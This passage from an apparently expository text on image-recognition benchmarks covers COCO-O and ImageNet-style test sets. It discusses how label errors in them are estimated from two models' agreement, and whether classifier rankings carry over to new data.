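In 2023, Mao and colleagues released COCO-O, a test set for detectors with six kinds of picture containing COCO's objects: scenes in bad weather, paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos and handmade objects. Faster R-CNN's AP was more than 50% lower on COCO-O than on COCO. Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors. Most of the older ones did poorly on the new images, while those built on very large pretrained models did much better.

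COCO-O is more like ObjectNet than ImageNetV2 because its images were chosen to differ from COCO's. A detector that fails to find a dog in a tattoo may still find dogs in ordinary photographs. AP also depends on how many objects each image contains and how completely annotators marked them, so the drop in AP reflects differences in annotation as well as style. A closer counterpart to ImageNetV2 would be a set of new Flickr photographs annotated by COCO's original procedure.

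### Label errors in the new test sets

Test sets that borrow ImageNet's classes can have label errors of their own. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many, using GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g because the two tend to make different mistakes. They kept the images for which both models gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer contradicted the label. Since two models can also be wrong together, the researchers measured how often this happened on ImageNet, using their corrected labels and only the classes in the test set concerned. They then subtracted that rate:

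estimated label errors = (share of labels contradicted − share of shared mistakes on ImageNet) × (images where the models agree)

| Test set | Images where the models agree | Labels contradicted | Shared mistakes on ImageNet | Estimated label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 |
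| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other depictions) | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 |
| CounterAnimal | 10,444 | 4.76% | 1.95% | 293 |

After the subtraction, an estimated 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images have wrong labels, so its label error rate is about 4.4%, not the 11.15% given earlier.

Volkov and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds. This assumes that the two models are wrong together no more often on the new images than on ImageNet, which is unlikely when the new images are harder. If shared mistakes were 1.5 times as common, the estimate would drop from 436 to about 275 for ImageNetV2 and to about 120 for ObjectNet. If they were 1.7 times as common on ObjectNet, they would account for all of the contradicted labels. The study's own results are evidence against the assumption for drawings, since all ten models it tested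 on ImageNet did worse on toys, drawings and other depictions than on single-label images in general.

The two rates are also calculated differently. On ImageNet, an answer counts as a mistake only if it matches none of the corrected labels, whereas most of the other test sets have one label per image. If both models answer "desk" for a photograph labelled "mouse", this counts as a contradiction on ImageNetV2 even though "mouse" is correct. Some of the 436 errors are probably labels like this, which are incomplete rather than wrong.

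Two other effects lower the estimate instead. The method finds no errors among images where the models disagree, which make up almost a third of ImageNetV2, and it misses any wrong label that both models repeat. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than the estimate. Checking a random sample of the contradicted labels by hand would resolve most of this uncertainty.

Volkov and colleagues also say that errors spread to these test sets at 1.7 to 5.8 times the ImageNet rate. These multiples come from dividing the third column of the table by the fourth, which contains the models' mistakes on corrected labels, not ImageNet's label errors. About 12% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong, so the estimates do not show that the newer test sets have worse labels than ImageNet.

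### Whether rankings carry over

The ranking of the classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested hardly changed. NASNet-large moved from 4th place to 1st and PNASNet-large from 1st to 3rd, but they were only 0.4 points apart on ImageNet and tied on ImageNetV2 after rounding. ResNet-152 stayed in 21st place and AlexNet in 64th. A lead of several points on ImageNet therefore reliably predicted which network would do better on similar new photographs, even though the ImageNet scores were more than 10 points too high.

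A smaller lead, such as half a point, could easily be due to chance on a test set of 10,000 images. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences when many models have similar scores. Anzaku and colleagues tested their 315 models on PatchML, a set of artificial images with two to nine cropped objects on a black background. The model that ranked 10th on PatchML ranked 81st on ImageNet, but its ImageNet accuracy was 86.3%, only 2.5 points below that of the model in 8th place.

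Rankings are much less stable between models trained in different ways. When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in 2021, they compared it with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%. CLIP scored 70.1% on ImageNetV2 and 72.3% on ObjectNet, while the ResNet scored 64.3% and 32.6%. The ResNet had trained on ImageNet's own images, which have the same sources and typical backgrounds as the validation set, while CLIP had trained on captioned pictures from across the web. Almost all of the networks in Recht and colleagues' study had trained on ImageNet, so its finding of a stable ranking applies only to supervised classifiers. When choosing between a supervised classifier and a vision-language model, it is safer to compare them on new photographs of the kind they will have to recognise.
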